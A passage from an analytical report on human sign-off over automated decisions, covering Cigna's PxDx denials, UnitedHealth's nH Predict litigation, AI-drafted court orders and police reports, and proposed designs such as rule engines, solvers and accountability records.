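In the autumn of 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed his own doctor's suspicion of a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, the insurer that managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill because the test was "not medically necessary". The letter bore the signature of a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, used internal records and interviews with former employees to reconstruct how Cigna produced such letters.

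The system, called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), holds a list of tests and treatments, each with the diagnoses that Cigna accepts as a reason for it. When the codes on a claim match the list, Cigna pays. When they don't, the system marks the claim for denial. Before PxDx, Cigna paid many small claims without looking at them, because a review by a nurse and a medical director could cost a few hundred dollars, more than the bill. With the list, denying a claim cost no more than paying it. In 2014 Cigna officials considered adding a test for nerve damage, and they went on to add it. They estimated that the company would then deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and would save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. In another document, the company estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal against a PxDx denial.

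According to the records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50. The medical director who signed van Terheyden's letter had 121,000 denials on her scorecard for January and February, which would take about 40 hours at the average pace. Former employees said the directors did not see patient records. The warehouse referee could have played the recording, but a director looking at a batch of PxDx denials had nothing to check them against.

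Cigna told PropPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a statement that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and stressed that the review takes place after treatment. Cigna also says that it automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims in this review, that the denials make up less than 1 per cent of all its claims, and that most patients owe nothing extra after a denial. Becker's reported in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* that, according to the company, a mismatched claim goes to a physician for individual review, with no more than 50 claims sent at a time.

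The 94 per cent figure is not evidence about how the doctors reviewed claims, since those claims never reached a doctor. Whether a lookup list counts as an algorithm matters little, because the question is what a doctor did after the list produced its result. Cigna and its former employee agree about the batches of 50 but disagree about whether anybody reviewed the claims in them. If the 1.2-second average is right, nobody did, but that figure comes from company documents that journalists saw, and no court has tested it.

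Speed also doesn't prove that a denial was wrong. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said it identified claims that the company had a right to refuse. A doctor's office that entered the wrong code can also resubmit. But a doctor who had van Terheyden's file should have paid his claim. When he appealed, a second medical director upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though the test had been ordered to find out whether he had one. The appeal letter, unlike the first, gave a reason specific to him, but the reason was bad. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the file and called the test medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

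ProPublica reported that in May 2023 a committee of the US House of Representatives asked Cigna for documents, joining several state and federal regulators. Patients also sued Cigna in a California federal court. In the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), they accuse the company of having its physicians use PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review".

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. For some of the patients, Judge Dale Drozd let through a claim that Cigna had breached its duties as administrator of their employers' plans. Courthouse News explains that he did so because Cigna's own terms required a human doctor to evaluate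 whether care was necessary. Cigna had argued that the plans gave it discretion to use an algorithm.

Mondaq misleadingly says the judge "found" that Cigna abused its discretion. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a breach. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied breaking the federal law on employee benefits. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October 2026 the patients asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people. More than three years after the first reports, nobody has established in court what the doctors did.

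### UnitedHealth: a forecast and a discharge date

Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022 and went to a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare insured him through Medicare Advantage, a private plan that provides the benefits of Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* summarises the complaint that his family's lawyers filed in November 2023. His doctor ordered physical therapy, but two and a half weeks later UnitedHealthcare decided that he could safely go home, although a therapist's notes still described paralysed and weak muscles. The insurer rejected his appeal. He stayed at the facility until he died about a year later, and paid around $150,000.

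The plaintiffs blame nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which belongs to the same group as the insurer. The tool compares a patient with a database of six million others and forecasts how long the patient will stay. The plaintiffs allege that naviHealth made its staff keep to the forecast and disciplined or dismissed those who did not. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the forecast, which is less than five hours for a 20-day stay. Staff would have some room to disagree with individual forecasts if the target applied to an average across hundreds of patients, but almost none if it applied to each patient.

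UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a different process. About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals) follow patients through their stays. They may approve further care but not refuse it. A coordinator who can't tell whether care is still necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who reviews the patient's clinical information against Medicare's criteria. The company says that these physicians make every adverse decision and do not rely on nH Predict. This account rests on declarations from company witnesses, and the plaintiffs dispute it.

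Even if every word is accurate, the forecast could affect who loses coverage. The company acknowledges that coordinators use it to help schedule reviews of whether a patient should stay, though it says that the final schedule depends on their clinical judgement. An early forecast may therefore bring a case to a physician sooner. The physician might decide honestly on the file without ever looking at the forecast, but would not have chosen when to consider the case, because the tool had helped to raise the question on day 17 instead of day 30.

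HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that the "90 per cent error rate" often quoted about the case is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. The complaint also says that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and the other 99,800 denials could be mostly right or mostly wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate may be well below 90 per cent, but there would be at least 180 mistakes.

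A Senate investigation reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the insurer began using the contractor naviHealth and the tool nH Predict in 2019. The insurer adopted both at the same time, so it's unclear from the increase how much each contributed.

In February 2025 John Tunheim, the federal judge in Minnesota, dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. He let two proceed, breach of contract and breach of the contractual duty of good faith. Both depend on the insurer's own documents, in which it told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The claims that survived in the Cigna case also depended on the company's promise that a qualified person would decide.

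The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to produce documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations, and what its internal AI Review Board did about the tool. The magistrate judge, Shannon Elkins, let it withhold the source code, data and rules, and wrote that whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions is an argument for later. The plaintiffs will therefore learn more about the pressure on the reviewers than about how the forecast is calculated, and evidence of that pressure is probably more useful for deciding whether the review was real.

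Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid because their premiums bought a claims review by clinicians that the company did not deliver. On that theory, everyone who paid for the promised review lost money. In August the company asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs replied that the request came more than a year too late.

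### Two court orders and a skipped check

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders that contained AI-generated errors. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against CorMedix, a drug company. A lawyer for the company pointed out that the opinion misreported the outcomes of earlier cases and attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law. When the state's lawyers objected, he replaced it with a corrected order that still blocked the law. He at first blamed the mistakes on clerical error.

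Both judges explained more fully in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked whether they had used AI. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and against his chambers' policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, as a drafting assistant to pull together information from the court's public file. Both judges said the drafts had gone onto the docket, the court's official record, before the usual review.

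This failure differs from the one alleged against the insurers. Cigna's doctors knew that software had chosen the claims in front of them, whereas the judges say that the people who should have checked these drafts never got the chance. That explains the false quotations, because clerks routinely check citations. It explains the judges' own reading less well. A clerk's check doesn't replace the judge's reading of an order, and a judge who knew who was suing might have noticed that the order named people who weren't parties to the case.

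Neals turned his unwritten ban into a written policy for clerks and interns. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently and staff to attach printed copies of the cited cases. A written ban helps only if people obey it, and the intern had already broken an unwritten one. The printouts are more promising because they put the source beside the claim. The experiments on explanations suggest that reviewers check more when checking takes little effort. But reviewers can't use a printed case to catch a wrong name or an unsupported statement about the evidence.

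Both errors surfaced within weeks because court orders are public and cite sources that anyone can look up, and the losing side has a reason to check them. Van Terheyden's first letter, by contrast, contained almost nothing he could look up.

### Police reports from body-camera audio

Axon, which makes Tasers and many police body cameras, released Draft One in 2024. It uses a language model to write the narrative of a police report from the audio recorded by an officer's camera. The officer must fill in gaps left in the draft, then certify that they have reviewed the text and take responsibility for it. Unlike an insurer's doctor, the officer was at the scene and can compare the draft with their memory as well as the recording. But the model works only from the audio, and a report is also supposed to say what the officer saw.

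Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police departments in 2024 that they would not accept narratives written with the help of AI. They had seen an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. They were concerned partly for the officers, who sign reports under penalty of perjury and would have to defend such a sentence in court. One example doesn't show how common such errors are, but this is the same kind of error as the warehouse worker's acknowledgement, a plausible detail that reads as though somebody had witnessed it.

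The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, investigated the product in 2025 and objected chiefly that it does not keep the model's draft. Only the edited report remains, so a defence lawyer can't tell which words the model wrote or whether the officer changed anything. The group quoted an Axon product manager as saying that this was deliberate, because storing drafts would create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

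Axon answered that the product follows long-standing practice, in which departments keep only the approved report. It added that officers remain responsible for every word, that its system logs each use of Draft One, and that the recording survives as evidence. The recording is a substantial safeguard because a lawyer can use it to find a false sentence, but it can't show how the sentence got into the report. When officers wrote their own first drafts, a discarded draft contained only the officer's wording, and the officer could still be questioned about it. A discarded Draft One text is the only evidence of whether the officer signed their own account or the software's. If the report and the video conflict, an officer can blame the software and nobody can prove otherwise. California has since passed a law requiring departments to keep the first draft.

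### Who paid

| Case | The signer | The institution | The vendor | The affected person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna | Publicity for three named doctors | Official inquiries, a continuing lawsuit and, eventually, van Terheyden's bill | None: Cigna ran its own system | Months of appeals over $350 |
| UnitedHealth (allegations) | No named physician is a defendant | A continuing lawsuit, no judgment | naviHealth, part of the same group, is a defendant | About $150,000 in Lokken's case |
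| Neals and Wingate | A public explanation to a senator | Replaced orders and new checks | No known penalty | Legal work to find and report the errors |
| Draft One | The risk of defending a false sentence under oath | Reports that some prosecutors will not accept | Criticism, no known penalty | Less evidence for challenging a report |

Signers have so far faced fewer consequences than Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone might suggest. Patients sued the insurers rather than the doctors, partly because the insurers have the money and the contracts. The closest example of a crumple zone is in the judges' letters, where much of the explanation is about an intern and a clerk, although both had chosen to use the tool. Police officers are more exposed to blame because they personally swear to the text, while the department and Axon decide how the software works.

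The signature is more useful to the insurers as a defence than as a way of assigning blame. When accused of letting software decide, each company points to its physicians, relying on documents that promised a physician would decide. If the plaintiffs prove that the doctors did not review the claims, the same documents will become evidence against the company. Until then, patients who did not appeal bear the cost. Cigna expected 95 per cent of the patients it refused through PxDx not to appeal. Van Terheyden, who did appeal, had the advantage of being a doctor.

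## Designs that divide the work between rule, model and person

The insurers, judges and police departments in those cases relied on a person to object to a finished result. Some researchers propose dividing the work differently, so that the person has to contribute something before a result exists, or so that the result comes from a program whose steps anyone can follow. Their proposals differ in which part of a ruling the model may write, and therefore in who can explain that part later.

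### A rule engine decides and the model translates

A rule engine is a program that stores a rule as explicit conditions and applies them to the facts. Governments have been writing some legislation in this form for several years, and *Confidently Wrong* mentions programmes in New Zealand, France and Germany. Unlike a rule engine, a language model can read a letter or talk to a claimant.

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes thirteen ways to combine a rule engine with a model. In one example, an applicant, Nora, asks whether she has a place on a master's programme. The model turns her question into a request with three fields, for the question type, the programme and the applicant. The engine runs the request and decides only if each field matches a list of known values. The model then receives the decision, "admitted" or "not admitted", and writes Nora a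 sentence. A checking program rejects the sentence unless it contains the engine's decision word.

The authors acknowledge that this check only looks for a string of letters, so if the engine's decision is "admitted", the sentence "You are not admitted" passes. They advise having the model also return the decision in a separate field that the program can compare exactly. Neither check covers the reasons, so a letter could state the right outcome and give a false reason for it. To catch this, they suggest having a second model read only the finished letter and list the facts in it, so that the engine can compare them with the facts the letter should contain.

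The facts that go into the engine need checking too. For each one, the model must copy the passage it relies on, and the program confirms that the passage appears in the source. A rule can also limit which facts each kind of document may establish.

Suppose the warehouse agency used this design. The model reads the transcript and reports that the worker acknowledged the policy. Because the worker never said so, the model can supply only an invented quotation, which the program rejects. The engine then has no value for "the worker knew the rule", so it leaves the case undecided and passes it to the referee, and the false finding does not reach a ruling.

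The false finding that the claimant acknowledged the policy is still accepted if the model supports it by quoting the manager's testimony that the company emailed the policy to all staff. The quotation is genuine, so the program accepts it, and the engine correctly derives a refusal from a false premise. A rule that an employer's testimony cannot establish what a worker knew would prevent this, but only if somebody thought to write it. The false finding could also reappear in the letter, because "refused because the claimant acknowledged the policy" contains the right decision word. Handschuh and colleagues call such errors "plausible but wrong" and say that nobody can detect them from the reply alone.

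Under this design, whoever encoded the rule is accountable for the logic. The referee is accountable for the facts the engine could not establish and for the outcome in the cases it left open.

An engine doesn't always improve accuracy. In simulated intake interviews, a system in which rules chose each question and a model judged the answers got all 770 runs right. A model that applied the rules alone did about as well up to 48 questions, but got only 39 of 60 interviews right at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96. The misconduct test has only four elements, so an engine might do little for the warehouse agency's accuracy. A better reason for the agency to use one is that a reader could trace each outcome to a rule. The researchers tested their own engine, mostly on synthetic interviews and with one family of models.

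### A solver derives the decision

A program can also show which assumptions a decision relies on. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. A language model breaks the trial's entry criteria into small conditions, such as a diagnosis or a minimum lab value, and looks for each one in the patient's record. It marks a condition "observed" if the record settles it, "imputed" if the record lacks the information but a written policy supplies a default, and "unresolved" if neither does.

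A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver then checks whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true at once. If φ stands for the trial's requirements and *S* for the patient's observed and imputed values, the patient is eligible exactly when φ and *S* can be true together. The solver may give unresolved conditions any value that makes this possible.

Suppose a trial admits only patients with stage IV cancer and adequate kidney function, and a patient has stage III cancer and no kidney test on file. The solver returns "ineligible" with three further outputs:

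- The decision trace is the derivation of the result, which here shows that the recorded stage contradicts the requirement.
- The assumptions are values that the decision relies on but that neither the record nor a policy supplies. Here the solver assumes adequate kidney function, which tells the clinician what to test if the cancer progresses.
- The pivotal conditions are the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision. Here that is the stage alone. The solver finds them by looking for the opposite result while overturning as few of the known values as possible.

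The evaluation measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of "eligible" verdicts that are right with the share of eligible patients the system finds. On 552 pairs of patients and trials, VERDICT scored 0.900 with GPT-4.1, and the best system without a solver scored 0.884. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 0.754 and 0.691. A panel of AI judges supplied the reference answers for this set, and a clinician checked only some of them. On 363 pairs with official human judgements, VERDICT led the best language-only system by 0.04 to 0.10, depending on the model.

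The larger differences concerned the systems' reasons. The researchers wrote a policy for missing information and applied it to each missing item, yet the language-only systems reached the decision the policy required in only 71 to 81 per cent of cases. In another test, they took patients whom a language-only system had rejected, rewrote their records to remove the stated obstacles and ran the system again. It changed its decision in 27 to 65 per cent of cases, depending on the system. Some of the rewrites were faulty, as a clinician who audited a sample found about 80 per cent of the changes valid. Even so, a person who signs a model's reasons may be signing reasons that had little to do with its recommendation.

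Changing the conditions that VERDICT identifies as pivotal always reverses its decision, but this follows mathematically from how it computes them. This holds for the encoded version of the case, and the model may have misread the original text. The researchers traced all 59 cases in which VERDICT's decision, using GPT-5-mini, differed from the official judgement. Of these, 31 came from differences in how to treat missing information, and only 10 from misreading the text. The patient records were synthetic and tidier than real ones. In 32 blind comparisons, a clinician preferred VERDICT's explanations 24 times and rival explanations three times.

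In the warehouse case, if the file establishes everything except whether the worker knew the rule, the result would depend on how the agency words its query to the solver.

| Question for the solver | Result | Listed assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Can all four conditions for refusal be true? | Yes, so refuse | The worker knew the rule |
| Can at least one of the four be false? | Yes, so pay | The worker did not know the rule |

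Whoever chose the question also chose which side loses when evidence is missing, and the appeals board could ask that person why. The agency could avoid the problem with a written policy that treats knowledge as unproven unless the employer shows it. VERDICT has the advantage of showing the assumption on the page, where a referee can reject it. A hurried referee might still skip it, and the researchers warn that structured explanations can look authoritative even when the model has misread the evidence.

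### The person decides first

Engines and solvers suit rules that someone can encode. For other rules, an office could change the order of the work. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) argues that AI tools should be "pre-conclusive", meaning people use them while reasoning but draw the conclusion themselves. In a strict version, the referee records an outcome with short reasons before the system shows the draft, and then explains any change of mind.

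The referee becomes answerable for reasons they held before a model suggested any, which was missing in the warehouse case. The experiments described earlier only partly support this design, because in one study most of its benefit disappeared once people saw the wrong advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in medical emergencies, notes only that the order can influence whether people accept a recommendation.

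In the warehouse office, the design works only if the referee decides each element separately. A referee who writes "knowledge: manager says policy emailed, worker not asked" straight after the hearing has a note that contradicts the draft's claim of an acknowledgement. A referee who records only "refuse" has nothing to check that claim against. The same result in the draft reassures the referee, and the false sentence goes into the ruling. Even after a careful first decision, the referee could leave the sentence in if they assume they forgot something that the model picked up from the full transcript.

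The main weakness is the time this takes. With fifteen minutes for each ruling, referees may enter a quick guess to unlock the draft, and the office would then have a record of independent judgement that nobody exercised. Writing four one-line findings at the end of the hearing would probably take less time than reconstructing the testimony three weeks later.

### The model drafts findings and the person concludes

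In another arrangement, the model drafts a finding on each element, links it to the evidence, and leaves the conclusion blank. The referee reads the evidence, accepts or rewrites each finding, and explains in writing why the elements do or do not amount to misconduct. The referee is accountable for the step from evidence to outcome, and can point to the passage that supports each finding.

The Los Angeles trial with law students, whose assistant gave quotations for each requirement, is the closest evidence that this helps reviewers. Afane and colleagues tested a similar breakdown without a human reviewer. Models told to withhold a decision when facts were missing also withheld decisions in clear cases. A staged checklist avoided both this error and that of deciding without enough facts, and it got 89 per cent of the Colorado questions right overall. The test shows that a model can notice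 missing facts in a tidy scenario, but it did not examine whether an official would act on that information.

In the warehouse case, the model needs a passage to support "The claimant acknowledged the policy". If it finds none and marks the element as unaddressed, the referee can see that nobody asked the worker and can reopen the hearing. But if the model links the sentence to the manager's testimony about the email and the referee doesn't open the link, the sentence stays in the draft.

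One of the patterns Handschuh and colleagues describe would make this less likely. The model returns only the ID numbers of passages, and the program prints those passages word for word. The referee would then read what the manager said about an email, without an added claim from the model about an acknowledgement. The referee would still have to decide whether an email proves knowledge, but would know that this was the question.

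The main weakness is omission, because a link shows where a finding came from but an exhibit the model missed has no link. If the worker had said at minute 41 that the company email did not work on the loading floor, and the model missed it, the page would still look complete. A referee could reduce this risk by searching the transcript for each element, but that would use up some of the time saved.

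### The model drafts both sides

In the version of the warehouse case where a child's school was calling, a single draft would leave out the rival answer. The model could instead draft the best ruling for refusing benefit and the best ruling for allowing it. The referee would choose one and explain why the other fails, and would therefore be answerable for the choice. If the referee refused benefit, they could tell the worker why they rejected the argument for allowing it.

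The idea is close to "evaluative AI", a proposal by the computer scientist Tim Miller. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts it with the usual "recommend and defend" approach. In its example, a system for examining skin lesions lists several plausible diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each, and leaves the judgement to the doctor. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes formal models of argument as a basis for evaluative AI.

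*ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a working program that computes which arguments in a dispute survive the objections to them. In one example, *Popov v. Hayashi*, an American lawsuit between two men who both claimed a baseball, the program accepts that each man had a legitimate claim. A user can read the objections and replies for any conclusion, or switch off an assumption and see which conclusions change. An engine does all this reasoning, and the language model only answers questions and translates.

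The evidence that two-sided support improves decisions is thin. Yin and colleagues wrote a position paper, and the program by Bowers and colleagues is a demonstration. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compares different kinds of support, including a balanced analysis of each possible answer, and stresses that researchers need to test which kind suits which task.

The obvious weakness is false balance. A model can write a fluent ruling for a hopeless case, so a referee who sees both rulings may think the question is closer than it is. The referee also has twice as much to read. If the model writes both rulings from the same faulty summary, the invented acknowledgement may appear in both.

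### Whoever encodes a rule interprets it

An engine applies the encoded rule the same way every time, so much of the responsibility moves to whoever encoded it. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes how work with Catala, a programming language for legislation, revealed that another encoding of French family benefits had left out a rule. The work also revealed "micro-choices" of interpretation in the rules on housing benefits. Researchers found these through legal analysis and interviews rather than by comparing programs' outputs, which would match if two programs made the same questionable choice.

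The warehouse case depends on such a choice, namely whether an email to all staff counts as knowledge of the rule. A programmer in the invented state who encodes "emailed" as "known" decides against the dismissed worker and everyone in the same position without hearing any of them. A referee who makes that mistake harms one claimant at a time. But the programmer's mistake is in one place, where a lawyer can find it and the agency can correct it for everyone.

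Language models can do the encoding too, which gives someone another draft to check. *Equitable Access to Justice* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, encoding a simplified hospital insurance policy, left out a condition about the first seven months, though it included conditions for six and twelve. The newer model o1-preview included it. Both models are now old, but this kind of error is not specific to them. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which uses models to turn policy documents into rules, warns that ambiguous or context-dependent language may still lead to incomplete or incorrect rules.

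Handschuh and colleagues would test each drafted rule on cases hidden from the model before a person adopts it. In all five trials with a simple rule about receipts, the model eventually produced a draft that passed all six hidden cases. They concede that a draft can pass every case and still be wrong in situations the cases don't cover. Bowers and colleagues show the user each proposed rule as an ordinary sentence and in formal notation, and the user must confirm it. The user is again signing off on text that a model drafted, and could do so without reading it. But an office confirms a rule once and applies it to thousands of claimants, so it can spend a day on a review that now takes a referee minutes.

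### Discretion in child welfare casework

Some provisions are hard to encode no matter how carefully people work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports Australian commentators' view that code suits prescriptive rules, but a person has to decide wherever a provision calls for judgement. The word "wilful" in the misconduct test calls for such judgement.

In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested how a model applies a written standard to such work. They collaborated with a Canadian child welfare agency that worried about keeping some families involved for too long. Its caseworkers agree a service plan with each family, which includes activities such as learning to control anger, and write notes on every contact. The researchers asked a language model whether each note showed progress on a planned activity. One researcher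 also read all 6,031 notes, from 100 families, and consulted two colleagues from the agency about ambiguous ones.

They measured agreement between model and reader with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Length of case | Kappa | Irrelevant notes that the model called relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 145 days | 0.60 | 27% |
| 146 to 232 days | 0.55 | 32% |
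| 233 to 387 days | 0.40 | 47% |
| 388 to 840 days | 0.47 | 38% |

Agreement was lower in the longer cases, the ones the agency most wanted to understand. Some of the errors came from the set-up. To protect the families, the researchers ran a small model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, on local computers, and removed names from the notes. The model therefore couldn't always identify which parent had done something, and it didn't recognise the initials of local hospitals. A larger model with fuller notes would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

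Other disagreements would remain. One plan said the agency would engage two separated parents in working with a family mediator. The parents were in conflict, and their caseworker ended up unwillingly mediating between them to arrange visits. The colleagues from the agency said managers might not count the caseworker's notes on this as progress on the plan, because mediation was not the caseworker's job. But the notes could also count, because caseworkers often go beyond their duties to build trust with families. No model could find the right answer, because the people who ran the service had not agreed on one.

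The written goals also went out of date. A plan might call for a parent to have positive contact with a child, but then the parent is put under house arrest and can't visit. In the longest cases, caseworkers increasingly dealt with new dangers that the plan did not mention. A program that measured caseworkers against the plan would record good work as a departure. An agency could rewrite the plan more often or define mediation precisely, but then whoever wrote the definition would be exercising the discretion that caseworkers now have. The study was about tracking progress, not signed legal decisions, so it supports this point by analogy.

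Handschuh and colleagues describe a pattern for rules that are only partly encodable. The engine decides the cases it can, and every case it leaves unknown goes to an officer. In the warehouse office, late appeals would go to the engine and disputes about wilfulness to the referee. In their example, the model also attaches a note that calls the applicant's admission "likely", "unlikely" or "unclear", with a reason. They say the note decides nothing, and they have not yet measured how well the pattern works. But an officer who reads "unlikely" before opening the file has received a recommendation on a case that the design reserves for a person. The agency could withhold the note until the referee has written down a view.

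## Designs for records, audits and the right to challenge

An agency that can't rebuild its workflow can still change what it keeps from each case, what it checks and what the claimant can dispute. The agency in the warehouse case keeps the recording, the exhibits and the signed ruling. These show that the worker never acknowledged the policy, but not whether the model or the referee wrote the sentence, or whether the referee read it before signing.

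### Which party answers for which record

In August 2026, Chaturvedi and colleagues ended their review by proposing the Layered Accountability Architecture Framework (LAAF). Its four layers are ordered by distance from the model, and at each one particular parties must keep certain records and answer for them. The last column below applies the framework to the warehouse office.

| Layer | Records | Who answers | In the warehouse office |
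|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and provenance | Model version, training-data record, risk disclosures | The company that trained or adapted the model | Which version wrote the draft |
| 2. Application and guardrails | Prompt, retrieved passages, rules for when the model must decline to answer | The tool's developer and the organisation using it | The heading "Claimant's acknowledgement of the rule" |
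| 3. Human review | Who reviewed, what they overrode and why | The organisation and the reviewing professional | The fifteen-minute allowance and the referee's sign-off |
| 4. Governance, audit and redress | Roles, audits, incident reports | The organisation | Whether anybody counts false acknowledgements and reopens the affected cases |

In their example, a doctor asks an AI tool for a summary of a patient's options for blood-thinning drugs. The tool cites a guideline for each claim and declines to address one point. The doctor strikes out an unsupported sentence and records why. A later audit finds that the tool keeps declining to address similar points, and the hospital changes the tool's settings. A similar audit could lead the warehouse agency to change its heading, but only if referees had been striking out the false acknowledgements.

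An agency can discipline a referee or rewrite a template, but it can't order the company behind the model to disclose its training data or warn it about updates. It can only choose another model, negotiate a better contract or rely on regulation. Chaturvedi and colleagues think accountability fails most often at this boundary between the first two layers.

The review describes LAAF as a synthesis of other people's work, and nobody has tested it in an office. The review also treats the EU AI Act's high-risk duties as having applied since August, although the EU had postponed them, so organisations are under less legal pressure to adopt such a framework than the review suggests. The review found that logging is already a standard product, whereas researchers have evaluated human review mostly in simulations. An agency can therefore buy good records for the second layer today, but has much less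 evidence to guide its spending on the third, where the warehouse referee signed the false sentence.

### Logging the system's steps and naming the people

Decision2Care, a research system for emergency medicine, shows how detailed the technical log can be. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system chooses tests, reads the results and names a diagnosis without writing any prose. At each step, a model gives a probability to every option on a fixed menu, and an ordinary program applies fixed rules to those probabilities. For example, the program orders a test if the probability that the test is needed is at least 0.5. The system logs the question, the information available at that point, the probabilities and the rule.

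The system takes about two seconds per case, so a reviewer can delete a test result, run the case again and see whether the diagnosis changes. The researchers did this with the records of 546 emergency admissions covering 12 diseases. Overall, the system got 86.5 per cent of the diagnoses right. When they removed two enzyme tests from the records of 37 patients with pancreatitis, accuracy for those patients fell by 54 percentage points. Removing any other source made no difference.

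The system's confidence was high enough to keep 269 of the 546 cases, and it flagged the rest for a clinician. Four of the 269 diagnoses were wrong, and each error could be traced in the log to a single imaging report. In one case, an ultrasound report described findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis" (an inflamed gallbladder), and the system used that as its diagnosis, although the hospital had recorded pancreatitis.

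The warehouse agency could run a similar test by deleting the manager's testimony about the email and asking the model again whether the worker knew the rule. If the answer changed, the referee would learn that the finding depended on that testimony. This is more reliable than asking the model to explain its reasoning, because a written explanation can leave out the evidence that produced the answer.

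However, the method needs a fixed set of possible answers, so it is better suited to deciding whether the worker knew the rule than to writing a page of reasons about wilfulness. The log also records what the system did, but not why a person agreed. Bao and colleagues tested the method on past records, and say researchers still need to find out how clinicians use the log and what resources reviewing it takes.

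Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a record about the people instead. They wrote it in October for companies that build the most advanced AI systems, whose important decisions include whether to train or release a model. The organisation would make the record before it acts, and it would cover five points:

- the people who provided the evidence
- any objections raised in advance, and by whom
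- the person who made the decision
- whether it was still possible to halt or reverse it
- the eventual result

They suggest a shorter version for the banks, hospitals, insurers and ministries that use these systems. It names the person who relied on the model and anyone with the power to overrule the model, then records the result.

An AI company makes a few momentous decisions, but an unemployment office issues thousands of rulings, too many to challenge each one in advance. The full record suits the agency's own choices better than individual cases. A named manager would have approved the fifteen-minute allowance, and a named colleague might have objected that nobody could check a hearing in that time. If the manager went ahead, the appeals board could read the objection and the answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want every AI agent to have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry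 date, because its instructions keep running after the person who wrote them has moved on. Templates also stay in use after their writers move on. If the warehouse agency's template had expired after a year, somebody would have had to reread the heading before renewing it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge two weak points in the proposal. If the record can't lead to any consequence, "the name is decoration". And if consequences depend on outcomes, managers will avoid hard decisions, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have reviewers ask whether the manager disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing. To protect objectors, they would keep their names out of the public summary and ensure that their pay and promotion did not depend on the decision going ahead.

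### Laws on drafted police reports

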